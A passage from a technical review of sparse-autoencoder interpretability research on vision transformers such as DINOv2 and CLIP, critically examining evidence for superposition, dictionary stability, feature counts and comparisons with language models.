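DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect reference points, because it compares the model's outputs with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes, one for whole images and one for masked patches. Fel, Wang and colleagues ran three tests on ImageNet validation images to look for mixtures in the activations. They describe the results as "compatible evidence, not proof".

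One test compared two kinds of path between tokens. Points along a straight line soon moved away from all real tokens, while a path that stepped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second result is almost guaranteed, because that path is made of steps between real tokens. The straight-line result is, if anything, a difficulty for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. In the two-head example, the halfway point between any two tokens is still in the square. The straight-line result fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens draw on different groups of archetypes, or if real tokens fill only a small part of the region.

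In another test, Fel, Wang and colleagues described each image's tokens as mixtures of archetypes drawn from that image. About ten archetypes gave an error as low as the sparse autoencoder's, which they find striking because every mixture has to stay inside the convex hull of the image's own tokens. But this method chooses new archetypes for each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions around a central point, so nine principal directions fitted to the same image with unrestricted weights would do at least as well. The test therefore confirms that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions. To support mixtures in particular, it would have to show that restricting the weights barely raises the error above that of principal directions.

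In the last test, the researchers looked for groups of archetypes by sorting them according to which ones are used together. They saw blocks of high values in the sorted matrix, as the hypothesis predicts. However, sorting any matrix this way tends to collect its high values into blocks, so one would need to sort a shuffled matrix for comparison. The researchers had used such a baseline when they studied the joint activity of latents.

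Even a perfect set of activation vectors would not be enough to identify the archetypes. In the two-head example, subtracting (0, 1) from both animal vectors and adding it to both colour vectors changes all four archetypes but none of the sums. Replacing head 1 with two heads that each cover half the distance between fox and rabbit would also leave the square unchanged. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique. They conclude that researchers would need the attention weights and activations of earlier layers to find the right one.

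In the conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the idea as a "working hypothesis". The evidence comes from one model, DINOv2-B, and includes no interventions on archetypes. A more direct test would record the output of each attention head over many images. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of archetypes chosen using some of the images should account for the head's outputs on new ones. Moving a token towards an archetype should also change the model's predictions until the token reaches the archetype, and moving it further should not change them any more.

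## What a fitted dictionary can and cannot prove

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes DINOv2's tokens with 32,000 directions, although each token has only 768 dimensions. This does not show that DINOv2 represents 32,000 features, or even more features than dimensions. The researchers chose the number of directions before fitting, and a sparse autoencoder can usually use extra ones because almost any added direction slightly lowers the reconstruction error. Before counting the directions as features, one has to rule out other reasons for the lower error.

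### Splitting and absorption

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list several ways latents fail to match concepts. In splitting, several latents divide one concept. In absorption, the latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples of that concept, and more specialised latents activate instead.

An invented layer with two channels shows why splitting helps. The first channel gives the strength of a striped pattern and the second gives the width of the stripes, so the two features are at right angles and there is no superposition. Broad stripes produce the activation vector (1, 0.2) and narrow stripes produce (1, −0.2). Suppose the dictionary may use only one latent per vector.

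| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per image | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0.04 |
| Broad stripes, narrow stripes | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the stripe latent removes the error without activating any more latents. If stripes came in many widths, each added latent, up to the tenth, would lower the error further, and the dictionary would have ten directions for a layer with two features. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because describing broad stripes exactly with separate latents for pattern and width gives a penalty of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while a single latent for broad stripes gives 1.02.

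Klotz and colleagues give a different example, in which the concept "striped belly" splits into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Whether this split is an error depends on how CLIP represents the concept. If CLIP has one feature for patterns and another for body parts, the latents are correct and "striped belly" describes a combination of the two features.

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. Suppose a layer represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) and "dalmatian" by (0, 1). Every dalmatian is a dog, so a picture of a dalmatian gives (1, 1).

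| Latents in the dictionary | Activations for a dalmatian | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 0), dalmatian (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Dog (1, 0), dalmatian (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparser dictionary has a dog latent that doesn't fire on dalmatians. Absorption distorts the geometry here but doesn't inflate the count, since there are still two latents for two features. The features are at right angles, but the latents' directions have an inner product of 0.71. Someone who measured only the dictionary could mistake that overlap for superposition.

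### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure that depends less directly on dictionary size. They add up the activation of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent $i$ a share $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of channels $N$ gives the degree of superposition:

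$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

$F$ is 4 when four latents have equal shares of the activation, and 1 when one latent has all of it. Shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28, so $F = e^{1.28}$, or about 3.6. In a layer with two channels, $\psi$ would be 3.6/2 = 1.8, which Bereska and colleagues would call superposition. In a layer with four channels, $\psi$ would be 0.9, and each feature could have had its own channel.

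Splitting latents inflates this number even though the network stays the same. If the largest latent splits into two with shares of 0.2 each, $F$ rises to 4.7, and the value for the layer with four channels rises from 0.9 to 1.2. If all four latents split evenly, $F$ doubles.

The measure can also be too low. Since $F$ weights latents by their total activation, rare ones barely count. Bereska and colleagues note that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features and have an $F$ of only 50. If such a layer had 100 channels, $\psi$ would be 0.5, even though the layer would have ten features per channel. This is a weakness in a measure of superposition, because superposition handles rare features best.

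The formula doesn't use the directions of the latents. If a layer had $N$ features at right angles, each of which could be positive or negative, the dictionary would need two latents for each feature, as it may have done for white and black shirts in DINOv2. If the latents had equal shares, $\psi$ would be 2 even though the features don't interfere with each other. This problem matters less in layers that follow a ReLU.

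### Validation and results in vision models

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with varying sparsity, each compressing 20 features into 5 channels. They calculated a reference value directly from each network's weights, then fitted sparse autoencoders with 40 latents to the activations and calculated $\psi$ from the autoencoders. The two values correlated at 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly. However, a measure that always returned twice the true value would correlate perfectly, so the correlation is little help in deciding whether a value just above 1 means superposition.

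Bereska and colleagues also checked whether the count keeps growing with the dictionary. In a network with 64 hidden channels, trained on a logic task, they varied the number of latents from half the number of channels to 16 times that number. The count levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01, which they attribute to splitting. A plateau is reassuring, but its height depends on the penalty, and there is no independent way to tell which penalty is right for a real network. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading the values as literal counts.

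Two further results suggest that the measure captures something real. As the researchers narrowed the layers of small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, $\psi$ reached 1, and then accuracy fell instead of $\psi$ going higher. The theory predicts little superposition in these models because their features are active on most inputs. In small networks trained with dropout, the feature count fell by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant storage, which Marshall and Kirchner had linked to dropout, leaves capacity for fewer features.

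The vision experiments used small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in ten categories. Bereska and colleagues treated every position in a layer as a separate sample and fitted four latents per channel. They report counts relative to the same network trained ordinarily. In the small networks, adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, as much as doubled the count with two categories and lowered it by up to 60 per cent with ten. In ResNet-18, it lowered the count by up to half in early layers and raised it up to fourfold in late ones.

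These ratios limit $\psi$ but don't determine its value. With four latents per channel, $\psi$ can't exceed 4. A late layer of ResNet-18 whose count rose fourfold must therefore have had a $\psi$ of about 1 or less before adversarial training, which by this measure is hardly any superposition. The layer may still have had many rare features, because the measure gives them little weight.

### Random directions and untrained networks

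*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how well a dictionary can score when it can't have learned anything about the network's features. It describes autoencoders for language models in which some parts are kept at or near random values. In one comparison, a fully trained autoencoder with 160 active latents explained 85 per cent of the variance, while a version whose dictionary directions had to stay near their random starting values explained 79 per cent. The second version's latents were also nearly as easy to interpret, according to an automatic score that measures how well a written description predicts when a latent is active.

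A fitted dictionary can have as many latents as the researcher chooses, and most of them will get a plausible label. Finding many interpretable latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has many features, unless the latents are clearly more interpretable than random ones.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained models. The paper adds that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual averages often fail to reveal them. A likely reason for the close scores is that a random network preserves much of the structure in its inputs, such as the recurring edges, colours and textures in photographs. A latent for blue sky might therefore reflect the photographs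 rather than anything the network learned.

Olson and colleagues compared DINOv2's latents with random vectors that were not equally sparse. Klotz and colleagues used a fairer control for CLIP's image vectors, a TopK autoencoder with untrained, random weights that still keeps only a fixed number of latents active. They also replaced the latents' activations with random numbers.

Several established scores failed this check. The monosemanticity score changed little between trained, untrained and random latents, as one would expect if it mostly rewards sparse activation. A measure of how well latents preserve the neighbourhoods of the original vectors was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. Only the two scores that Klotz and colleagues developed, which compare latents with human labels, fell clearly for both untrained and random latents on both image collections.

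The untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which keeps the directions nearly random but trains the rest of the autoencoder. Repeating that experiment on DINOv2 or CLIP would show how much the vision results depend on learned directions.

### Different random starts

If latents correspond to features, fitting the dictionary again should produce roughly the same directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested this by fitting each dictionary four times to the same activations with different random seeds. They paired the directions in one dictionary one-to-one with those in another, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This average is the stability score, and a score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their latents.

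For dictionaries of 2,000 latents fitted to DINOv2, TopK autoencoders scored 0.54 and autoencoders with an L1 penalty scored 0.71. Two sets of 2,000 random directions would score about 0.13 at most, so the fits have something in common. Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that about half the concepts recur in a new fit. The average score alone can't establish that, because it would be the same if every direction had moved by a similar amount.

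If half the directions do recur, two fits would give 3,000 different directions. Further fits would add more even though the layer stays the same, so the total can't be the number of features. But this instability isn't evidence against superposition either. If DINOv2 had 20,000 features, a dictionary with 2,000 latents could include only some of them, and each fit might find a different subset. In that case, a larger share of directions should recur between fits of larger dictionaries, at least until splitting adds differences of its own.

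There is also a mathematical reason to expect independent fits to disagree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent fits, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and activations. According to the paper, most sparse autoencoders need pairs of nearly opposite directions, and these pairs are a known obstacle to identifiability. Dictionary methods that allow negative weights can use one direction in place of such a pair.

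### The dispute over archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder as a remedy. Its relaxed version scored 0.93 on the same test, which they attributed to the constraint that keeps each direction close to the convex hull of real activation vectors. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue instead, in *Ablating Archetypes*, that the dictionaries agree at the end of training because they were identical at the start.

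The argument depends on how the method builds its directions. A clustering step first produces a fixed set of centres $C$, and the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the small permitted deviation. At the start, $W$ is the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ is zero, so $D = C$. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs begin with exactly the same directions. The seed changes only the encoder and the order of the data. An ordinary autoencoder begins each run with different random directions, which makes the comparison unequal.

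Brzozowski and Chung tested this on DINOv2 patch tokens from pictures of rabbits, using the example code that accompanied the archetypal method. They report distance as 1 minus the average cosine between matched directions, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variance rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 57.3 |
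| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0 |

The last two rows are the same model implemented in two ways, so they count as one result. That result still counts against the original explanation, because an ordinary autoencoder whose runs start from the same point agrees more closely between runs than the archetypal one does, and it reconstructs the tokens better. The constraint isn't needed for the stability, and the archetypal runs drifted further apart from their common starting point.

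The vision experiment does not rule out that the constraint could make dictionaries converge from different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung tested this only on Pythia-160m, a small language model, by giving each run random values of $W$ and $\Lambda$. The archetypal dictionaries began about 0.88 apart, by a slightly looser measure of distance, and ended 0.35 apart. Ordinary TopK dictionaries ended 0.17 apart, so the constrained dictionaries did converge, but more slowly. Running the same experiment on DINOv2, preferably with more than one category of image and several sparsity settings, would answer the question for vision models.

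Their other objection is that directions can look similar by cosine because of a shared offset that carries no information about what distinguishes them. The activation vectors of DINOv2 have a mean well away from zero, and every cluster centre contains a share of it. In the rabbit data, the average cosine between two centres was 0.30, and it fell to zero after the researchers subtracted the mean. The archetypal paper states that the data were standardised, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

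The offset may also explain some of the crowding in DINOv2's archetypal dictionaries. If directions of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.30, at least about 30 per cent of their total squared length lies along one axis. The archetypal dictionary of 2,000 latents had about 17 per cent on one axis. Refitting it to centred tokens would show how much crowding remains.

Archetypal directions may still be the network's features. They matched the classifier's weight vectors in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt better than ordinary directions did, at least in large dictionaries. But their agreement between runs no longer counts as independent evidence that they are the network's features.

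The table shows which of these controls researchers have run on each kind of model.

| Control | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors or an untrained autoencoder | Olson and colleagues; Klotz and colleagues | – |
| Training around nearly fixed random directions | – | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Untrained network | Klindt and colleagues, for cluster directions | *Automated Interpretability Metrics* |
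| Different random starts, ordinary autoencoder | Fel, Lubana and colleagues; Brzozowski and Chung | Brzozowski and Chung |
| Different random starts, archetypal autoencoder | – | Brzozowski and Chung |

### Checking latents against human labels

Human labels on the images provide a reference that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Klotz and colleagues used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as wing colour, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they looked for the latent whose active images best matched the images with that label. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most of the images with that label and on few others.

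Because a concept can split across several latents, they also allowed up to three latents per label. Their procedure picks the best latent, removes the images it covers, and looks for another latent to cover the rest. A label counts as present if any of the chosen latents is active. This works for a concept that has split into kinds, such as broad and narrow stripes, but not for their own example of a striped belly, which requires the stripe latent and the belly latent to be active together. Accepting either latent would also count striped wings and plain bellies.

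Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents in every type of autoencoder. Some of this advantage is unavoidable, because the procedure adds a latent only if it improves the score. Klotz and colleagues remove at least part of it by subtracting the score that an untrained dictionary of the same size gets under the same rule. All the dictionaries still scored well below linear probes trained on the labels, so CLIP's vectors contain information about these attributes that the latents don't isolate.

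A latent may match a label only because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labeled feature. A latent for water might match the label for webbed feet, for example. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain belly that becomes striped. They checked whether the latents matched to "striped" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off. The score would be 2 if both happened in every pair and 0 if nothing changed. For COCO they only removed objects, so the highest possible score is 1. A classifier and people checked that the edits had worked.

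The results, from dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, are discouraging for very large dictionaries. On the bird photographs, two of the four types of autoencoder matched the labels best with 256 and 512 latents, and their scores on the edited pairs followed a similar pattern. TopK autoencoders matched the labels best with 2,048 latents, but their latents responded to the edits much less reliably at that size than in small dictionaries. On COCO, responses to the edits generally weakened once dictionaries grew beyond about 1,000 latents, although one type continued to improve up to 2,048.

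CLIP's image vector has at least 768 dimensions, and the best dictionaries for two of the types had fewer latents than that, so a dictionary did not need to be larger than the layer to be useful for these labels. Splitting could explain why larger dictionaries did worse, since three latents may cover only part of a concept that has split into ten. Larger dictionaries might also do better with more images, as there are only about 12,000 bird photographs.

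These experiments can't show how many features CLIP has. The edited bird pictures cover 45 attributes, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so each attribute could have its own perpendicular direction. The experiments do provide a better way to decide which latents to count as features. A latent that switches on when stripes appear and otherwise stays unchanged is better supported as a feature than one whose top images merely look striped.

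### Comparing two encoders

Researchers often measure the similarity of two networks by comparing their activation vectors on the same images. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that two networks could represent the same features in superposition and still get a low score, because each arranges the overlapping directions differently.

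Suppose two networks both represent wheels, snouts and curves in two channels. In network A, the directions for wheels and snouts are at right angles, and the one for curves lies halfway between them. In network B, wheels and curves are at right angles and snouts lie in between. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ contain the inner products between the feature directions of each network, Liu and colleagues show that two common similarity measures both approach

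$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} (G_a)_{ij}\,(G_b)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G_a)_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G_b)_{ij}^2}}$$

when there are many images and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. For A and B this gives 0.8, even though the networks represent exactly the same three things. With more features per dimension the loss is larger. If two networks wrote the same 6,144 features along independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected score would be about 0.11.

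The similarity score can rank pairs of networks wrongly. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two that shared all of them, because the second pair packed its features more tightly. Comparing recovered features instead should avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate autoencoder to each simulated system, with as many latents as there were true features, and recovered much of the lost similarity as long as the systems were not too compressed.

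They then looked for the same effect in DINO and CLIP models, using class tokens for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For 630 pairs of layers, they used linear regression to predict one model's activation vectors, first from the other model's activation vectors and then from that other model's latents. On held-out photographs, the latents gave better predictions for most pairs, which is the direction the theory predicts.

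However, Liu and colleagues fitted the autoencoders for the real models jointly in pairs, and each model's latents had to reconstruct the other model's activation vectors as well as its own. This trained the latents to predict the same vectors that the regression later tested them on. There were also twice as many latents as channels, and the encoder includes a nonlinear step. A small nonlinear network fitted to this task could easily outperform a linear map, whether or not either model uses superposition.

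Fitting a separate autoencoder to each real model, as in the simulations, would remove the most serious of these problems. One could also repeat the joint fit without the sparsity limit. If the latents then predicted the other model just as well, the improvement would come from the extra flexibility, not from separating overlapping features.

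## How vision models compare with language models

Vision and language models could differ in how much superposition they use and in the kind of features they store that way. No accepted measure of the amount covers both types of model. Shi and colleagues count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension, but each count holds only for a given class of decoders, distribution of feature values and permitted error, and photographs and sentences have different distributions of features. They also list seven different quantities called capacity. In practice, researchers instead compare how many single channels they can interpret and how many latents a dictionary uses to describe one token.

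### Single channels

The contrast between vision and language models goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which observed that many channels in the early layers of InceptionV1 each correspond to one recognisable feature, such as a curve, while such channels seemed rare in large language models. The researchers based this on their impression of models they had studied and did not count the channels.

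*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported probing experiments on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many features depended on combinations of several channels. In the middle layers, some broader properties of the text seemed to have dedicated channels. InceptionV1 shows roughly the opposite order, with readable channels early and the channel that responds to both cats and cars later.

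Later counts in vision models have not settled how these models compare with language models, because the counts depend heavily on the method used. A difference between a vision model's count and a language model's would reflect the methods as much as the models.

A privileged basis is not enough to make channels readable. The ReLU gives convolutional layers a privileged basis, and this has been proposed as a reason their channels are easier to read than those of language models. But the language-model channels in this comparison mostly belong to the hidden layers of MLPs, which also have a privileged basis, and many channels in the later layers of InceptionV1 are polysemantic despite their ReLU.

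The width of a layer relative to its task is a more promising explanation. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has to distinguish 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) at its input, using a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. By the limit on linear decoders given earlier, the best linear estimates of whether each token is present could recover on average only about 768/50,257, or 1.5 per cent, of the variance. A decoder that picks the closest direction could still identify every token, because only one is present at a time.

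A vision transformer does not have this problem at its input. A patch 16 pixels wide has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, so a layer with 768 dimensions could hold all of them without overlap. A patch 32 pixels wide has 3,072 values, but neighbouring pixels are so alike that the model can probably compress them with little loss. This argument covers only the input, because deeper layers of both kinds of model represent properties that nobody has listed. A language model also does not have to keep every token as a separate feature.

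The third proposed cause is sparsity. Most words are rare, while edges and textures are nearly everywhere in photographs, so the theory predicts less superposition for the basic properties of images than for words. That would fit InceptionV1, whose early channels are readable. Object categories are rare in both images and text, so the difference should shrink in later layers. One could separate the effects of sparsity and architecture by training the same small transformer on artificial images in which basic properties appear at chosen rates.

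### How many latents a token uses

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 pretrained dictionaries for vision transformers in *Prisma*, along with software for studying them. The dictionaries map 768 dimensions to 49,152 latents. The table shows the average number of active latents (L0) in the residual stream for the ReLU dictionaries, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. One dictionary covers both kinds of token, except in the patch-only column.

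| Layer | CLIP, all tokens | CLIP, class token | CLIP, patch-only dictionary | DINO, all tokens | DINO, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 989 | 507 | 347 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 935 | 989 | 616 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 1,007 | 962 | 950 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 855 | 1,105 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 89 | 835 | 839 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 829 | 1,085 | 1,084 |

The corresponding figure for GPT-2 small is 12 to 74. In their steering study, Joseph and colleagues compared CLIP with the same GPT-2 dictionaries and reported 300 to 700 latents per patch token, against 20 to 50 per language token. They describe the difference as 3- to 14-fold, but those ranges allow for a 6- to 35-fold difference.

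Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provide a second example from a language model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They fitted three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The next table gives these numbers as shares of the layer's width and of the dictionary.

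| Model and dictionary | L0 | Share of width (%) | Share of dictionary (%) | Variance rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ReLU, all tokens | 718–2,068 | 93–269 | 1.5–4.2 | 91–99 |
| CLIP, ReLU, patches, without layer 10 | 758–1,008 | 99–131 | 1.5–2.1 | 99 |
| CLIP, ReLU, patches, layer 10 | 89 | 12 | 0.2 | 72 |
| CLIP, ReLU, class token only | 314–935 | 41–122 | 0.6–1.9 | 65–96 |
| CLIP, TopK, class token only | 64 | 8 | 0.1 | 84–96 |
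| DINO, ReLU, all tokens | 507–1,105 | 66–144 | 1.0–2.2 | 90–99 |
| GPT-2 small | 12–74 | 2–10 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million latents | Under 300 | Width not published | Under 0.03 | At least 65 |

The share of dictionary features that are active is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on the size of the dictionary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the upper limit on this share falls from 0.03 per cent with the smallest dictionary to 0.0009 per cent with the largest. The number of active features relative to the width is more informative because it affects whether a decoder could recover those features.

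### Whether images really need more latents

An L0 above the width of the layer is never necessary. If a thousand latents with positive activations add up to a vector in 768 dimensions, at most 768 of them can produce the same vector with adjusted positive activations. A dictionary made of each channel axis and its opposite would rebuild every vector perfectly with at most 768 active latents. Most of the ReLU dictionaries for patch tokens are therefore no sparser than the original channels.

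The strength of the sparsity penalty seems to explain much of this. Most of the patch-only dictionaries used a coefficient of $10^{-7}$ or less. The one for layer 10 used $10^{-4}$, and its L0 was 89, compared with 855 in layer 9 and 829 in layer 11. It also explained 72 per cent of the variance instead of 99. CLIP's patches are unlikely to become ten times simpler for a single layer.

Results for the class token show even more clearly that L0, the number of active latents, depends on the dictionary. L0 therefore evidently does not measure how much information a token contains. At layer 11, a ReLU dictionary used 386 latents on the average class token and explained 65 per cent of the variance, while a TopK dictionary of the same size used 64 and explained 84 per cent. The same pattern appears at layers 8, 9 and 10. At layer 0, where the class token has hardly begun to collect information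 about the image, the class-only ReLU dictionary activated 935 latents, while the dictionary for all tokens activated only 40.

Other dictionaries for vision transformers are as sparse as those for language models, or sparser. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues explained more than 88 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's tokens with eight latents per token, in a layer as wide as GPT-2's. But the settings don't explain all of the gap between vision and language models. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic latents in their TopK dictionaries with 64 or 128 active latents, and concluded that images may need more. A very dense dictionary can still be useful. Researchers have steered the output of Kandinsky, an image generator, using a dictionary for its image encoder that has 122,631 latents active on each class token.

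Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the high numbers in vision. Images may contain more information per token than text. CLIP divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024, so each CLIP token covers a larger share of the input. Class tokens and patch tokens may need different numbers of latents. The methods for fitting dictionaries, which come from work on language models, may work poorly on images.

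The argument about token counts is plausible but hard to assess from totals. An image of 50 tokens with 500 active latents each has 25,000 activations. A full GPT-2 text of 1,024 tokens, with 12 to 74 active latents each, has about 12,000 to 76,000. These ranges overlap, but there is no particular reason to expect one photograph to need as many activations as 1,024 text tokens. A more informative test would fit dictionaries to models that differ only in patch size and compare L0 at the same reconstruction error. If the argument is right, smaller patches should need fewer active latents each.

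The explanation based on token type has some support within a single dictionary. In CLIP, the class token activates few latents in the early layers and about as many as the patches by the last layers. In DINO, however, the class token activates 959 latents at layer 1, more than the overall average of 549, and the two numbers are nearly equal from layer 4 onwards. The pattern in CLIP therefore isn't a general property of class tokens. It could come from CLIP's training on captions, but the dictionaries for the two models may also have used different penalties.

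Comparing L0, the number of active latents, within one dictionary can tell us about the images. In the steering study, Joseph and colleagues found that patches near the centre of the image activate more latents than those near the edge, in both the first and last layers. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so we would expect this pattern if L0 partly depends on content. L0 also varies widely among patch tokens, which they link to the unusually large tokens that vision transformers produce.

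### What a high L0 would mean for superposition

Even if images did need more latents per token, that would count against superposition rather than for it. Interference grows with the number of active features. For random directions of length 1 and $k$ active features of strength 1, the false signal in the reading of any one feature has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{m}}$$

In 768 dimensions, the false signal is about 0.1 times the size of the true one with eight active features, 0.25 times with 50, and 1.14 times with 1,000. Better decoders can tolerate more interference, but only up to a limit. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear decoder that has to work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of their number. Sparse optimisation can work with a width proportional to their number, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 active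 features, a width of 768 is smaller than the number of active features.

The latents in the densest dictionaries cannot all be separate features of similar strength that the model could read back. Many are probably very weak but still add to L0, which counts an activation of 0.001 the same as one of 10. Plotting reconstruction error against L0 for both kinds of model, with the same dictionary type and expansion factor, would compare them better than any single pair of numbers.

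Bereska and colleagues also applied their effective number of features, a count that gives weak latents little weight, to the small language model Pythia-70M. This count peaked in the early MLPs and then declined. Their vision results are only relative counts, so the two sets of results do not show whether vision or language models have more features per dimension.

### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

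Joseph and colleagues found several cases in which replacing a model's activation vectors with a dictionary's reconstruction slightly improved the model. Normally this makes the model somewhat worse, because the reconstruction leaves something out. With the TopK dictionaries for CLIP's class token, the improvement appeared from layer 7 onwards and grew with depth. It also appeared with the ReLU dictionaries for all tokens, in layers 7 to 10 of CLIP and in layers 4 to 7 and 10 of DINO. Hugo Fry had earlier reported the same for CLIP's final layer.

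The improvements are small. In the best TopK case, CLIP's loss on ImageNet fell from 6.762 to 6.758. Guessing evenly among 1,000 categories gives a loss of $\ln 1000$, or 6.908, so CLIP appears barely better than guessing. The calculation probably used CLIP's similarities between image and text without the large scaling factor that CLIP normally applies. If so, the loss mainly reflects how much the correct category's similarity exceeds the average, and the dictionary raised this margin by about 3 per cent. Classification accuracy would show whether the change matters.

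In one MLP, the reported recovery is 136 per cent, but removing that MLP's output raises the loss by only about 0.006, so a gain of a few thousandths looks large as a percentage. The DINO result is easier to interpret, since its loss starts at 1.885. The reconstruction at layer 7 lowered it to 1.869.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries remove noise. If that noise were interference between overlapping features, the result would support superposition. But the dictionaries were trained on ImageNet photographs and the test uses ImageNet categories, so the dictionaries may instead leave out directions that CLIP needs for other kinds of images. Projecting onto the principal directions of the same photographs would be a useful control, because it also removes minor variation but does not separate overlapping features.

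### Language dictionaries applied to images

Another approach is to describe images with latents learned from text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). They kept both models fixed and trained only a linear map that turns CLIP's 256 patch tokens into inputs for Gemma. They then took existing dictionaries for Gemma, which had been fitted to text, and applied them to these visual tokens at each of the 26 layers.

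In the early layers, the dictionaries reconstructed the visual tokens poorly and activated many more latents than they did on text. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents both approached their values for text at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues also took the three most active latents for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in the picture. Matches became more common at about the same depth.

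*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three image encoders and three language models. The two Gemma models behaved as before. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the visual tokens remained dense and hard to reconstruct at every layer. Yet with DINOv2 as the encoder, Llama correctly answered about 77 per cent of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, so a language model can evidently use visual information that its text dictionary describes badly.

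Kravets and colleagues then added the dictionary's reconstruction error over the first five layers to the training objective of the linear map. After this training, visual tokens activated about as few latents as text did, from the first layer on. This doesn't show that images are naturally as sparse as text, because the training pushed the map toward producing vectors that resemble those of text and left the image encoder's own activation vectors unchanged.

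The sparse tokens in this experiment therefore do not contradict the dense ones in *Prisma*. *Prisma* describes the vectors inside the image encoder with dictionaries fitted to images. Kravets and colleagues describe what reaches the language model after a trained map, with dictionaries fitted to text. Without the added objective, they also find dense visual tokens. (They report averages of 5 to 9 as well, but these count how many different image tokens have the strongest activation across the layers, so they are not L0 values.)

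The choice of fitting data also affects how well dictionaries work on text. *Line of Sight* (2025) mainly used image captions to fit dictionaries to a model that handles both images and text. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly on questions about pictures. Replacing all tokens, including those of the question, lowered it nearly to chance. The paper attributes this drop to multiple-choice questions differing too much from the captions in the fitting data.

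Kravets and colleagues also tested whether text latents have the expected effects on images. They selected the patches covering an object and subtracted one concept's direction or added another's, for example to turn a cat into a dog in the model's description. A language model scored 100 attempts of each kind on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Image tokens | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
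| DINOv2, trained to fit the text dictionary | 1.43 | 1.46 |
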